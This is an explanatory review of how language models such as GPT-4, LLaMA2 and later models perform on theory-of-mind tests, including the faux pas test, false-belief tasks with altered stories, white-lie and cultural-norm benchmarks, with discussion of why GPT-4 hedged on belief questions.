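In Holl-Etten and colleagues' other test of tactlessness, the Social Stories Questionnaire, respondents pick out the lines that could upset someone. They are not asked what the speaker knew. The test has ten stories, each in three sections. Ten of the 30 sections contain a blatantly upsetting remark, ten contain a subtle one and ten contain none. In a blatant example, Kate greets an old friend after five years by telling her that she has more lines on her face.

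GPT-4 found 63% of the 20 upsetting remarks in English and 67% in German, while GPT-3.5 found 20% in English and 28% in German. In an earlier study, neurotypical women found 70%, neurotypical men 60% and men with Asperger syndrome 50%.

GPT-4 found more than nine of the ten blatant remarks but fewer than four of the ten subtle ones, a difference its average does not show. In the battery, it recognised that the listener was hurt but did not give a definite answer about what the speaker knew, whereas in this test it often missed the hurt itself. The score also leaves out the ten harmless sections, so it does not measure how often GPT-4 wrongly judged a harmless remark offensive.

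### Models of 2025 and 2026

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task. The faux pas task has 127 items, each with one multiple-choice question: "Which sentence is inappropriate?" In one story, Xiao Wang tells a classmate that his mother works in the school cafeteria. Another classmate, Xiaofang, then walks over and says that the cafeteria ladies all look scary. The model either picks one of three sentences from the story or answers that none of them is inappropriate.

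This is close to the identification question in the children's test, which even some weak models handled well. In 2023, Flan-T5-xl answered that question correctly for nine of ten stories but passed only four stories overall. A model can often find the answer by looking for the one unkind sentence, without working out what Xiaofang knew. The task also seems to have no control stories, since Tong and colleagues describe its scenes as containing a typical faux pas. If so, a model would lose no marks for always reporting an offence.

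Most of the models' scores were between 80% and 95% on emotion, desire, and a group of tasks that covers faux pas, sarcasm, lies and jokes. Human annotators agreed on 93% of the faux pas answers, so there is little room to improve on the best models. GPT-5.1 generated most of the stories from examples the researchers had written, and people then checked them. Having GPT-5.1 generate the stories may make the items easier for it and similar models.

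A model that scores well here might still do poorly on the belief question. In another CogToM task, someone reveals where treasure is hidden while other characters come and go or sleep, and the model must work out who knows what. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on a task about hidden emotions. Many faux pas also depend on who knows what, as in the story of the girl who arrives too late to hear that Simon is ill. However, Tong and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

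Reasoning before answering seems to help on related tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models were more robust than other models to changes in the prompt or the task. Their tests included Sally-Anne stories, the Strange Stories and altered versions of simple tasks, but not the faux pas test, so neither their study nor CogToM shows how current models answer the belief question.

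## Why did GPT-4 fail the faux pas test when a weaker model passed?

When GPT-4 got the belief question wrong, it nearly always answered that the story did not make clear what the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments to find out whether GPT-4 could not work out the likely answer, or could but did not commit to it. When they asked which possibility was more likely, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. This suggests it could work out the answer, but why it did not commit to it is less certain. LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score was partly due to the correct answer being the same for every story.

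### Three explanations

Strachan and colleagues considered three hypotheses. The first, failure of inference, is that the model does not work out the speaker's state of mind. The curtains story never says that it is hurtful to call a friend's new curtains horrible. A reader has to supply that norm to see that Lisa probably did not know they were new, and a model that cannot draw on anything outside the text would be unable to make that inference.

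The second hypothesis is named after Buridan's ass, a philosophical puzzle in which a donkey starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Under this hypothesis, the model can come up with the right answer as one of several possibilities, but it does not rank them. Under the third, hyperconservatism, the model ranks the speaker's ignorance as the most likely explanation but will not commit to it.

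All three explanations fit the reply that it is unclear whether Lisa knew. To separate them, the researchers changed the belief question to ask whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know.

| Hypothesis | Predicted response to the new question |
|---|---|
| Failure of inference | The model does not offer "didn't know" as a plausible explanation |
| Buridan's ass | The model gives several explanations and treats them as equally plausible |
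| Hyperconservatism | The model answers that the speaker more likely didn't know |

The original answers were already weak evidence against the second hypothesis. A model unable to choose between two explanations should often mention both, but giving credit for any mention of the speaker's ignorance had barely raised GPT-4's score.

### Asking which is more likely

The faux pas likelihood test used the same 15 stories as the battery, and each GPT model took it 15 times in April and May 2023. If a model recognised the offence but then answered "knew" or "unclear", the tester asked for the most likely explanation of the remark. A right answer to this follow-up earned half marks.

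GPT-4 never needed the extra question and always answered that the speaker more likely did not know. GPT-3.5, which had scored close to zero under the original wording, now needed prompting on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%.

A model that could not produce the right answer would have failed this test, and one with no preference between the answers would have got about half of them right by guessing. Strachan and colleagues therefore favour hyperconservatism. But the new wording also changes what counts as a sensible reply. "The story doesn't say" is a natural response to "Did she know?" but an odd one to "Which is more likely?" The result shows that GPT-4 could rank the two possibilities when asked to, but not that it had already ranked them and held the answer back when asked the original question. Strachan and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT models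 may not make such inferences spontaneously.

The reasons the models volunteered were also weaker than their scores suggested. The best reasons were hypothetical, such as that Alice would have been more careful if she had realised that Emma hadn't heard the competition results. Strachan and colleagues found few of these. More often, the models repeated a relevant event from the story, such as a girl arriving after the teacher's announcement. Most often, they argued in a circle, for example by saying that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the remark without realising that Jill had just bought them. People give circular reasons too, so this doesn't prove that the models were guessing, but a model that said "didn't know" out of habit could produce the same sentence.

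### The answer that never changed

Strachan and colleagues did not use the test's control stories, so all 15 stories contained a faux pas and "didn't know" was always the right answer. A model with an ignorance bias would get full marks under either wording.

One reviewer of the study complained that the right answers never varied, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Without giving GPT-4 any story, the reviewer had asked it whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, and it almost always said yes. The researchers replied that a habit of saying yes would lower the score on the belief question, where the right answer is no, but they agreed that a habit of saying no could explain a high score.

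By then the researchers had a model, LLaMA2, that might have it. They had added LLaMA2 because another reviewer asked for a model that anyone could download, so that others could repeat the study. It went on to score higher than people on the faux pas test.

### Six stories in three versions

For the belief likelihood test, the researchers wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one, Jeremy has saved for months to buy a bright green convertible, and he parks it in front of his office. His colleague Sophie then arrives and makes a remark:

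- In the faux pas version, she says that the ugliest car she has ever seen is parked outside.
- In the neutral version, she says that her alarm clock broke that morning.
- In the knowledge-implied version, she says that she would love to go for a ride after work.

The question in every version is whether Sophie more likely knew or didn't know that the car was Jeremy's. "Didn't know" counts as −1, "knew" as +1, and an answer that favours neither as 0. The neutral version has no right answer, but it shows which way a respondent leans when the remark gives no clue. The other two versions should move answers in opposite directions from that baseline.

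Three imaginary respondents show why this works better than the original test. One always says "didn't know", one always says it is impossible to tell, and one bases its answer on the story. The table gives their scores on the original belief question for ten faux pas stories, then their average on each version of the new test.

| Respondent | Original test | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
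|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "didn't know" | 10 out of 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always unsure | 0 out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by the story | 10 out of 10 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The original test gives full marks to both the first respondent, who could answer without reading the stories, and the third, who understood them. In the new test, only the third respondent's answers change between versions. Someone who says "knew" half the time and "didn't know" the other half could also average 0 in the neutral version, so the researchers compared how often each answer occurred as well as the averages.

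Each model answered each of the 18 items 15 times, for 270 answers in total, always in a new chat so that one version of an item could not influence another. About 900 people answered one item each. The models took the test in October and November 2023, so this GPT-4 may not have been the version that took the battery in April.

| | More "didn't know" after a faux pas than after a neutral remark? | More "knew" when knowledge was implied than after a neutral remark? | Unsure: faux pas | Unsure: neutral | Unsure: knowledge implied |
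|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Yes | 11 of 303 | 28 of 303 | 0 of 298 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | 6 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 17 of 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Yes | No clear difference | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

GPT-4's answers moved in both directions, as people's did. It was unsure in 47% of its neutral answers, compared with 9% for people, but declining to choose is reasonable when a remark about a broken alarm clock gives no clue to whose car is outside. It hedged much less when the remark did contain a clue, though it was still unsure in 19% of the knowledge-implied answers, where nobody in the human sample was. Some of those clues are fairly weak. In one story, Jane has bought her brother a box of sweets for Christmas, and he says he can't wait to indulge his sweet tooth, which he might well say without knowing about the present.

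GPT-4 also appears to have had no ignorance bias. Its answers to the faux pas and neutral versions differed so much (χ² = 109, where 0 would mean identical answers) that at least two-thirds of its 48 definite answers to the neutral version must have been "knew". A model inclined to assume ignorance would have answered "didn't know" more often.

LLaMA2's result is harder to interpret. It answered "didn't know" significantly more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so it was not giving that answer every time. By the same kind of calculation, at least 18 of its 90 answers after neutral remarks must have been "knew". But its answers differed little between a remark that implied knowledge, such as an offer to go for a ride in the car, and a neutral one, such as a complaint about an alarm clock. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.56, which hardly favours either a difference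 or no difference. In their abstract, Strachan and colleagues call LLaMA2's superiority over people illusory, with an ignorance bias as a possible cause. In their discussion they say only that its success may be illusory, which fits this evidence better.

LLaMA2 may instead have relied on a narrower surface cue. If it tended to answer "didn't know" whenever a remark was insulting, it would score very well on the original test and distinguish the faux pas version from the neutral one without tracking what anyone knew.

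A model could also pass all three versions by using a similar shortcut. The speaker insults something in every faux pas version and in none of the knowledge-implied ones. The model could therefore answer "didn't know" after an insult, "knew" after a friendly remark on the same subject, and "unsure" after a change of subject. A fourth version, in which Sophie tells Jeremy that his new car is the ugliest she has ever seen, would test for this, because she is rude and plainly knows whose car it is. The experiment rules out a fixed answer as the explanation for GPT-4's success, but without such a version it does not rule out every surface cue.

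### Did training cause the hedging?

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 hedged because OpenAI had trained it not to make unsupported claims. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training to reduce hallucinations, which include details a model adds to a text it is supposed to rely on. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding this kind of error. The curtains story does not say that Lisa did not know, so a model trained this way might well decline to assert it. The report also acknowledges that GPT-4 tended to hedge, sometimes inappropriately, as when some versions hedged on whether women should be allowed to vote.

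It is plausible that training against unsupported claims causes GPT-4's hedging, but nobody tested this by comparing the model before and after that training. The explanation also fits the GPT-3.5 results badly. If it were right, the model that better avoids unsupported claims should hedge more, but which model hedged more depended on the question. Under the original wording, GPT-3.5 failed far more often than GPT-4, nearly always by calling the story unclear. When the question asked which was more likely, GPT-3.5 gave no unsure answers in the three-version test, while GPT-4 gave 65.

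One reviewer also objected that if GPT-4 were generally reluctant to go beyond the text, it should have failed the hinting task too, since the friend in the hot room never says that she wants the window open. The researchers replied that the hinting task invites speculation, whereas the belief question requires a commitment. This distinction is fair, but it means the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. "What does she really mean?" assumes that there is something to infer, while "Did she know?" can be taken as a question about what the story establishes, and a careful reader with no special training might answer that the story doesn't specify.

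One reviewer shared GPT-4's intuition about a story in which an uncle reveals that he dislikes apple pie when there is one for him to eat. The reviewer thought the uncle might have known what kind of pie it was and assumed that his family had remembered his tastes. The researchers replied that only 78% of people gave the expected answer to this story, compared with 92% for the curtains story. The expected answer is therefore less certain for some stories than for others, and hedging is not always too cautious.

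Strachan and colleagues also suggest, more broadly, that people settle on the most likely interpretation because they find social uncertainty unpleasant and have to decide how to act, while a model has no body and no such decisions to make. But LLaMA2 has no body either, and it committed to an answer every time in the three-version test.

Research on factual questions makes a general training effect look less likely. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA2, on 284 multiple-choice exam questions between June and November 2023. When not asked to express certainty or explain their reasoning, the models used words of certainty or doubt in no more than 5% of answers. When they sounded certain, they were wrong 47% of the time. The researchers traced much of this overconfidence to training on ratings from people who disliked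 uncertain wording.

That pressure remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which learn from human preferences and then score another model's answers during its training. All the reward models in the study scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they included an expression of doubt. If training made GPT-4 hedge about Lisa, something more specific, such as the penalty for adding to a given text, must have outweighed the general push towards sounding sure.

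Later evidence from social stories shows that GPT-4 hedged often, but not why. When Holl-Etten and colleagues piloted their tests in 2023, the GPT models usually offered several possible interpretations, so the final prompt asked for the single most likely one. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 used more words such as "maybe" on the faux pas test than GPT-3.5, in both English and German. This difference fits the training explanation better than the battery's results do. On their Story Comprehension Test, however, GPT-3.5 hedged more than GPT-4 in German and less in English.

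GPT-4's hedging also did not track its mistakes. Over ten English runs, it hedged in 27 answers each about the surprise party and the flat with the new curtains, and in 19 to 21 answers about each of the other stories. It earned 95% of the points on the party story but 83% on the curtains story, and it did as badly on the competition story as on the curtains story while hedging less. Holl-Etten and colleagues leave open whether the hedging reflects real uncertainty or a style picked up in training. In the three-version test, by contrast, GPT-4 expressed uncertainty mainly where the story gave no clue. Hedging within an answer and refusing to choose one may therefore have different causes.

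More recent models seem to err in the other direction, at least on general questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Some questions left out what they referred to, so a model had to ask for clarification or guess. Of the 471 answers that a model gave without asking, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. If current models treat stories in the same way, they should be more willing than GPT-4 was to say that Lisa didn't know about the curtains. They might also be more willing to say whether Sophie knew whose car it was when all she had mentioned was her alarm clock.

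## Does the faux pas test measure knowledge of social norms?

The faux pas test only partly measures knowledge of social norms, because each story also tests reasoning about beliefs. The test-taker has to recognise that a remark was tactless and would hurt the listener, which requires knowledge of norms, and also work out that the speaker did not know or remember the fact that made it hurtful. GPT-4's trouble in 2023 was with the reasoning about beliefs.

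### One part without the other

Many children pass the norm part of the test before the belief part. Wang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Age-Related Changes in Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood*, gave two faux pas stories to 126 Chinese and 83 Australian children aged between five and a half and twelve. After each story, the children answered six questions, each with two possible answers. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly for both stories.

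| Question | Chinese children | Australian children |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone say something they should not have said? | 86 | 84 |
| What was it? | 81 | 93 |
| How does the listener feel? | 97 | 96 |
| Did the speaker want to upset the listener? | 75 | 75 |
| Comprehension question | 90 | 82 |
| Did the speaker know? | 47 | 57 |

Nearly all the children knew that the listener was hurt, but only about half recognised in both stories that the speaker was unaware. The gap was widest among Chinese children under eight, 91% of whom reported a bad remark in both stories, while only 20% answered the belief question correctly in both, below the 25% expected from guessing. Both stories contained a faux pas, so a child who always said "yes" would have done well on the question about whether there was a bad remark, but most of the youngest children could also pick out the remark.

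Adults can show the reverse pattern. In a faux pas test that researchers gave in 12 countries, one scene has someone mistake a restaurant customer for a waiter. All the English participants called this a faux pas, but only 65% of the Canadians did, according to *Questioning the Universal Application of Neurocognitive Tests*, a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute. The other Canadians presumably recognized the mistake but did not think it tactless.

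Some developmental psychologists classify the faux pas test as a measure of recognising transgressions of social norms. Wang and colleagues follow a scheme that does this and classifies the Strange Stories separately, as a measure of social reasoning. Their results are consistent with that separation, since children's scores on the two tests were almost unrelated after controlling for age and vocabulary (r = 0.06 in China and 0.03 in Australia). However, a score based on two faux pas stories is too coarse to correlate strongly with anything.

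The label fits the differences between children's scores less well. A child passed a story only by answering all six questions correctly, and children missed the belief question most often. It was also the only question on which age made a significant difference once the researchers controlled for vocabulary. The total score therefore depended heavily on the belief question, which is not about norms.

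Respondents can also fail the belief question when they correctly recognise a faux pas. *Does Faux Pas Detection in Adult Autism Reflect Differences in Social Cognition* quotes a definition from the test's developers, in which the speaker talks without considering whether the listener might not want to hear it. That covers thoughtlessness as well as ignorance. Lisa could have known that Jill's curtains were new and not thought before she spoke. A respondent who read the story this way would fail the belief question.

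### False alarms on the offence question

The belief likelihood test is a better check on the norm part because only one of the three versions of each story contains an insult. Strachan and colleagues asked the offence question in all three versions, though they were mainly interested in what the speaker knew. The table shows the percentage of times each respondent answered that someone had said something they should not have.

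| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 separated the tactless remarks from the neutral ones by 85 percentage points, compared with 64 for people. A habit of saying "yes" cannot explain its answers. Although a reviewer found that GPT-4 usually said "yes" to the offence question without a story, it did so only 15% of the time when given a neutral one.

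People and GPT-4 both reported more offences when the remark implied knowledge than when it was neutral. Some of these reports may be reasonable, since hoping for a ride in a colleague's new car is a little forward, and a brother who mentions his sweet tooth just before Christmas may be revealing that he has found his present.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 look much weaker. LLaMA2's perfect score on the tactless remarks is not evidence of norm knowledge, because it gave the same answer to a complaint about a broken alarm clock. It was still sensitive to the difference, since an insult changed how often it answered "didn't know" to the belief question.

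GPT-3.5's false alarms are harder to explain, because earlier in 2023 ChatGPT had reported no offence in any of the ten control stories of the children's test. The two tests used different stories and instructions, and probably different versions of the model, and any of these could have affected the results. A model's false-alarm rate on one set of stories does not reliably predict its rate on another.

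### Why did people excuse the speaker?

All three models reported an offence in every faux pas version, while people did so 84% of the time. This gap may not mean that the models know social norms better, because some of these people may have been judging blame rather than offence, as a sizeable minority did in the original battery.

Strachan and colleagues quote an answer from the battery in which the respondent said that nothing in the story was "wrong" but correctly guessed that the tester had in mind the uncle's remark about disliking apple pie.

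People who excuse the speaker for not knowing have already worked out what the speaker believed, but they lose the mark for the norm question. The two questions are therefore not independent, and someone who thinks harder about what the speaker knew can get a lower total score. The models may have said "yes" because they understood the norm question as intended, or because they gave no weight to the speaker's innocence, and they would score the same in both cases.

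Different wording could reduce the problem. The adult version of the test also asks whether anyone said something "awkward", and a respondent can call a remark awkward without blaming anyone. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such tests, describes the later question about why the speaker made the remark as checking whether the respondent understood that it was unintentional. Wang and colleagues asked directly whether the speaker wanted to upset the listener, which lets a child say separately that the speaker meant no harm.

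### Irony, jokes and changes of subject

People expect more than tact from each other in conversation. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models with 374 people on seven tasks: deceits such as white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, coherence, and remarks that break a rule of conversation such as "be relevant". Each task had 20 to 40 multiple-choice items. In most of them, one wrong option was a literal reading of the remark, and others shared words or associations with the story.

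In a typical rule-breaking item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte here is unbelievable. The right answer is that Jane does not want to discuss the man, while the literal answer is that she thinks the latte is the best in town.

The best models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's Flan-T5-xl, did nearly as well as people on some tasks. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal answer, as people did. Models as a group did worst on humour, irony and the rule-breaking remarks. Hu and colleagues point out that the speaker violates the listener's expectations in all three, and suggest that models may fail to represent certain social expectations.

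This is weak evidence that the models did not know norms of tact. Jane's reply breaks an expectation about relevance, but it need not hurt anyone. Some of the jokes depended on other knowledge, such as knowing that cutting a pie into four pieces instead of eight does not make it smaller. The deceits are closer to tact, and they were not among the tasks the models did worst on. The results are also old, and in the 2023 battery GPT-4 made fewer irony errors than people, although the items were different.

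In a follow-up, Hu and colleagues shuffled the words of the stories, and the best models still did reasonably well on every task tested except metaphor. This raises a different doubt about the models' successes, because a model that can choose the right answer from a jumbled story must rely heavily on the vocabulary, the question and the answer options. The researchers did not test people on the jumbled stories, but expected people to do worse.

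### White lies

A white lie is the reverse of a faux pas: the speaker knows that the truth would hurt and says something else. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 100 conversations and about 6,700 questions about such lies. People outlined each conversation, and GPT-4o turned the outline into dialogue in separate steps, so that it never had to invent a white lie.

In one conversation, four friends chat about food. While Pearl is away making a phone call, Jamey tells Marithza that he prefers casual places and that upscale restaurants are expensive. Pearl comes back and suggests a new Italian restaurant at the weekend, and Jamey says he has to work. The questions include whether this was true, why he said it, and which of the others could tell he was lying. To answer them all, a model has to track who heard what and recognize that Jamey is sparing Pearl's feelings.

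Twelve people answered questions on 15 of the conversations. They were right 92% of the time about whether the statement was true and 95% of the time about the reason for it. The table shows the multiple-choice scores, in per cent, for two of the models when they answered without reasoning first.

| Kind of lie | GPT-4o: true or not | GPT-4o: reason | DeepSeek-V3: true or not | DeepSeek-V3: reason |
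|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of something politely | 42 | 11 | 36 | 25 |
| Preserving a child's imagination | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Softening sad news | 86 | 0 | 86 | 100 |
| Building confidence | 44 | 88 | 44 | 94 |
| Hiding a mistake | 56 | 81 | 69 | 69 |

Both models did well on lies such as telling a child that Santa is real, which a model can recognise as false without following the conversation. They did worst on polite excuses like Jamey's. GPT-4o's 11% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have favoured wrong answers. It may have taken the excuses at face value, since it also misjudged most of them when asked whether they were true. Reasoning step by step raised its score on that question to 72%, but only to 25% on the reasons.

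No model reached 50% when Liu and colleagues required it both to spot the lie and to give the right reason. They conclude that models fail to grasp the motives behind white lies. The gap between models and people is large, but some of the data suggest that it has other causes too. On questions about the reasons for softening sad news, all three OpenAI models scored 0% and every other model scored 100%. This split looks more like a choice between two defensible answers than a difference in understanding. In the polite-excuse group, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got only half of the simplest factual questions right, while GPT-4o got them all. This could mean that o1 often failed to answer in the required format.

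The models did much worse when they had to write the reason themselves instead of choosing from options. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 75% to between 26% and 36%, and GPT-4o fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. Each range comes from three automatic methods of matching a written answer to the nearest option. The drop shows that the options helped the models, but nobody gave people the written task, so the results don't show how far the models trailed people without options.

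### Whose norms does the answer key follow?

*TactfulToM* is in English only, and Liu and colleagues note that people in some other cultures communicate more indirectly. The faux pas test has the same limitation, and research on people shows that it affects scores. *Does culture shape our understanding of others' thoughts and emotions?*, by Quesque, Coutrot and colleagues, tested 587 healthy people in 12 countries. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, differences between countries accounted for more than 20% of the variation in scores, and the researchers could separate this from translation problems.

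The English participants scored best on the faux pas test, which came from the United Kingdom. They all thought it normal to give up a bus seat for an elderly person, while 21% of the Chinese participants called it a faux pas, according to Inserm. Under a fixed answer key, those replies count as errors in social understanding, although they may be accurate reports of a different norm.

Results on other stories seem to vary less between cultures. Wang and colleagues found that 33% of the Chinese children and 37% of the Australians passed both stories. The difference was not significant, although they had expected the Chinese children to do worse. The two groups clearly differed only on the question about which remark was tactless. In each story, one character says something hurtful to another, and norms about hurtful remarks probably depend less on local custom than norms about how to treat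 waiters or when to give up a seat.

A different norm can also change the right answer to the belief question. Among friends who value bluntness, Lisa's remark about the curtains would be much weaker evidence of ignorance, and "it's unclear" would be a better answer than "no". A respondent with different norms can therefore lose marks on both the norm part and the belief part.

Language models predict some social norms well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings of how appropriate 555 everyday scenarios were. This task tests little besides knowledge of norms, because it doesn't require working out what a speaker knew.

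Models are much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, each an everyday behaviour in a particular situation. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models also predicted poorly which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 (1 would be perfect). They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

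When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings were closest or second closest to those they gave for the United States, and also close to those for Britain. If models apply the same default to faux pas stories, it fits a British answer key and helps their scores as it helps those of the English participants. GPT-4 scored equally on the adult test in English and German, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because both versions used the same stories.

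A test of Persian etiquette shows what happens when the default is wrong. Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse offers they mean to accept. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger to be his guest this time, the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces 450 role-play scenes, 70% of which call for taarof. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. For example, when an employee offers the chief executive a traditional tea, refusing it would seem disrespectful.

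GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models gave a suitable reply in only 34 to 42% of the scenes that called for taarof, compared with 76 to 93% of the others. In the scenes that called for it, native Persian speakers replied suitably 82% of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60% and non-Iranians 42%, so the best model did about as well as the non-Iranians. Most of the failures were not rude. Thanking the driver warmly and getting out, for example, is good manners in many places but a faux pas in Iran. An automatic classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 42% of them met Persian expectations.

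These scores understate the models' knowledge of taarof. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Removing the mention of Iran from the English scenes barely changed the larger models' scores, so they had hardly been using it. Local languages helped less in the 90-society study, where average correlations rose by only 0.04 to 0.12. A language can also be too broad to indicate a particular country's norms. Eriksson and colleagues used the same Arabic questionnaire for Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either Arabic or English.

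Eriksson and colleagues compared each estimate with the answers people in that society had given, rather than with a fixed key. Researchers could score faux pas stories the same way, by asking local people whether the remark was tactless and whether the speaker probably knew. A model that disagreed with the British key but agreed with the local answers would then get credit for knowing the norm.

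## Which small changes to a story make models fail?

In 2023, a model could pass a familiar false-belief story but fail it after a small change that let the character know the truth. Reasoning models released since then handle most of these changes. But in a January 2026 study, nearly all of them still failed when someone moved an object to a spot in plain sight while a character was away.

### Forty new tasks with controls

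The dispute over altered stories began with a preprint by Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who revised it several times before a journal published it in 2024. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), tested 11 models on 40 new false-belief tasks, 20 about a mislabelled container and 20 about a moved object. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models were trained on text from before September 2021, so they are unlikely to have seen the stories.

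In one container story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside. The model had to complete two sentences, one about what Sam would see if she opened the bag and one about what she would tell a friend she had found. GPT-4 correctly answered popcorn for the first and chocolate for the second in all 1,000 attempts at each sentence.

Kosinski added three true-belief controls to each task to catch models that assume the character is always mistaken. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside and she believes him. In the controls for the moved-object stories, the character watches the move, hears about it, or comes back to find the object where it was. Each task's four stories also had reversed versions, with popcorn and chocolate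 swapped in the popcorn task, for example. A model solved a task only if it correctly completed all 16 sentences across these eight stories.

GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as the average score of six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies. It solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks. GPT-3.5 and an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, each solved 20%, and most of the other models solved none.

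The comparison with children is rough because Kosinski's scoring was stricter than that of most studies of children. As with the all-four rule in the faux pas test, a model could fail many tasks because of a few mistakes. A model that solved only 20% of the tasks could still have been right on 90% of the sentences.

Kosinski also showed GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would report popcorn. Its prediction began to shift to chocolate once the label appeared, but became certain only after the sentence stating that Sam did not look inside. The prediction therefore depended on both the label and what Sam could see.

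In the first version of the study, which had no true-belief controls, davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. Davinci-003 fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. So on two-thirds of the tasks it could still solve after the revision, it failed at least one story in which the character knew the truth. Models could still use other shortcuts to pass the tasks with controls, and Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for further tests to rule out explanations such as learned associations.

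### Ullman's eight alterations

Before Kosinski added his controls, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman had already shown that davinci-003 failed when a character had a way of knowing the truth. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories from the first version and altered each in four ways. He then measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence with each answer. (He calls the model GPT-3.5, but it is not the one that ran in ChatGPT.)

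In the original container story, the model gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the end of a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. The model also had to fill in what Sam loves eating, in a sentence that says she is delighted to have found the bag. The table gives the model's preferred answer for each sentence after the changes to the story.

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | She believes the bag is full of… | She loves eating… |
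|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) | Popcorn (58%) |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate (98%) | Chocolate (78%) |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) | Chocolate (81%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) | Chocolate (63%) |

The most striking failure is on the story in which Sam wrote the label herself, since she has just put the popcorn in the bag. The story in which she cannot read is less clear. She can't see into the bag either, so she has no more reason to think it holds popcorn than chocolate, and neither word is a good completion. The model's answer shows that it relied on a label Sam couldn't read, but not that it missed an obvious alternative.

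Some of these answers were also fragile. In the transparent-bag story, Ullman first reported that the model got both sentences wrong, but later found that an accidental double space in his prompt had changed its answer to the second one.

The order of events mattered too. Across the variations he tried, Ullman found that the model relied heavily on the label when Sam read it at the end of the story. In his testimony story, the friend speaks before Sam reads the label. In Kosinski's later control, the cousin calls after Sam has read it, which makes the right answer easier for a model that gives too much weight to the last thing mentioned. Even GPT-4 answered "popcorn" slightly less often when the label came last. It gave that answer 88.5% of the time when Sam looked inside and then read the label, and almost always in the other two popcorn controls.

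In the original moved-object story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. The model correctly predicted that John would look in the basket, giving this a 98% probability. Each of Ullman's changes makes the box the right answer.

| Change to the story | He thinks the cat is in (or on) the… | He will look in (or on) the… |
|---|---|---|
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent plastic box | Chest (94%) | Chest (90%) |
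| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | Basket (97%) | Basket (74%) |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | Basket (97%) | Basket (94%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket (99%) | Basket (54%) |

The question about Mark is the clearest test of the four because it adds no new fact for the model to overlook. Mark moved the cat himself, yet the model gave a 99% probability that he thinks it is in the basket.

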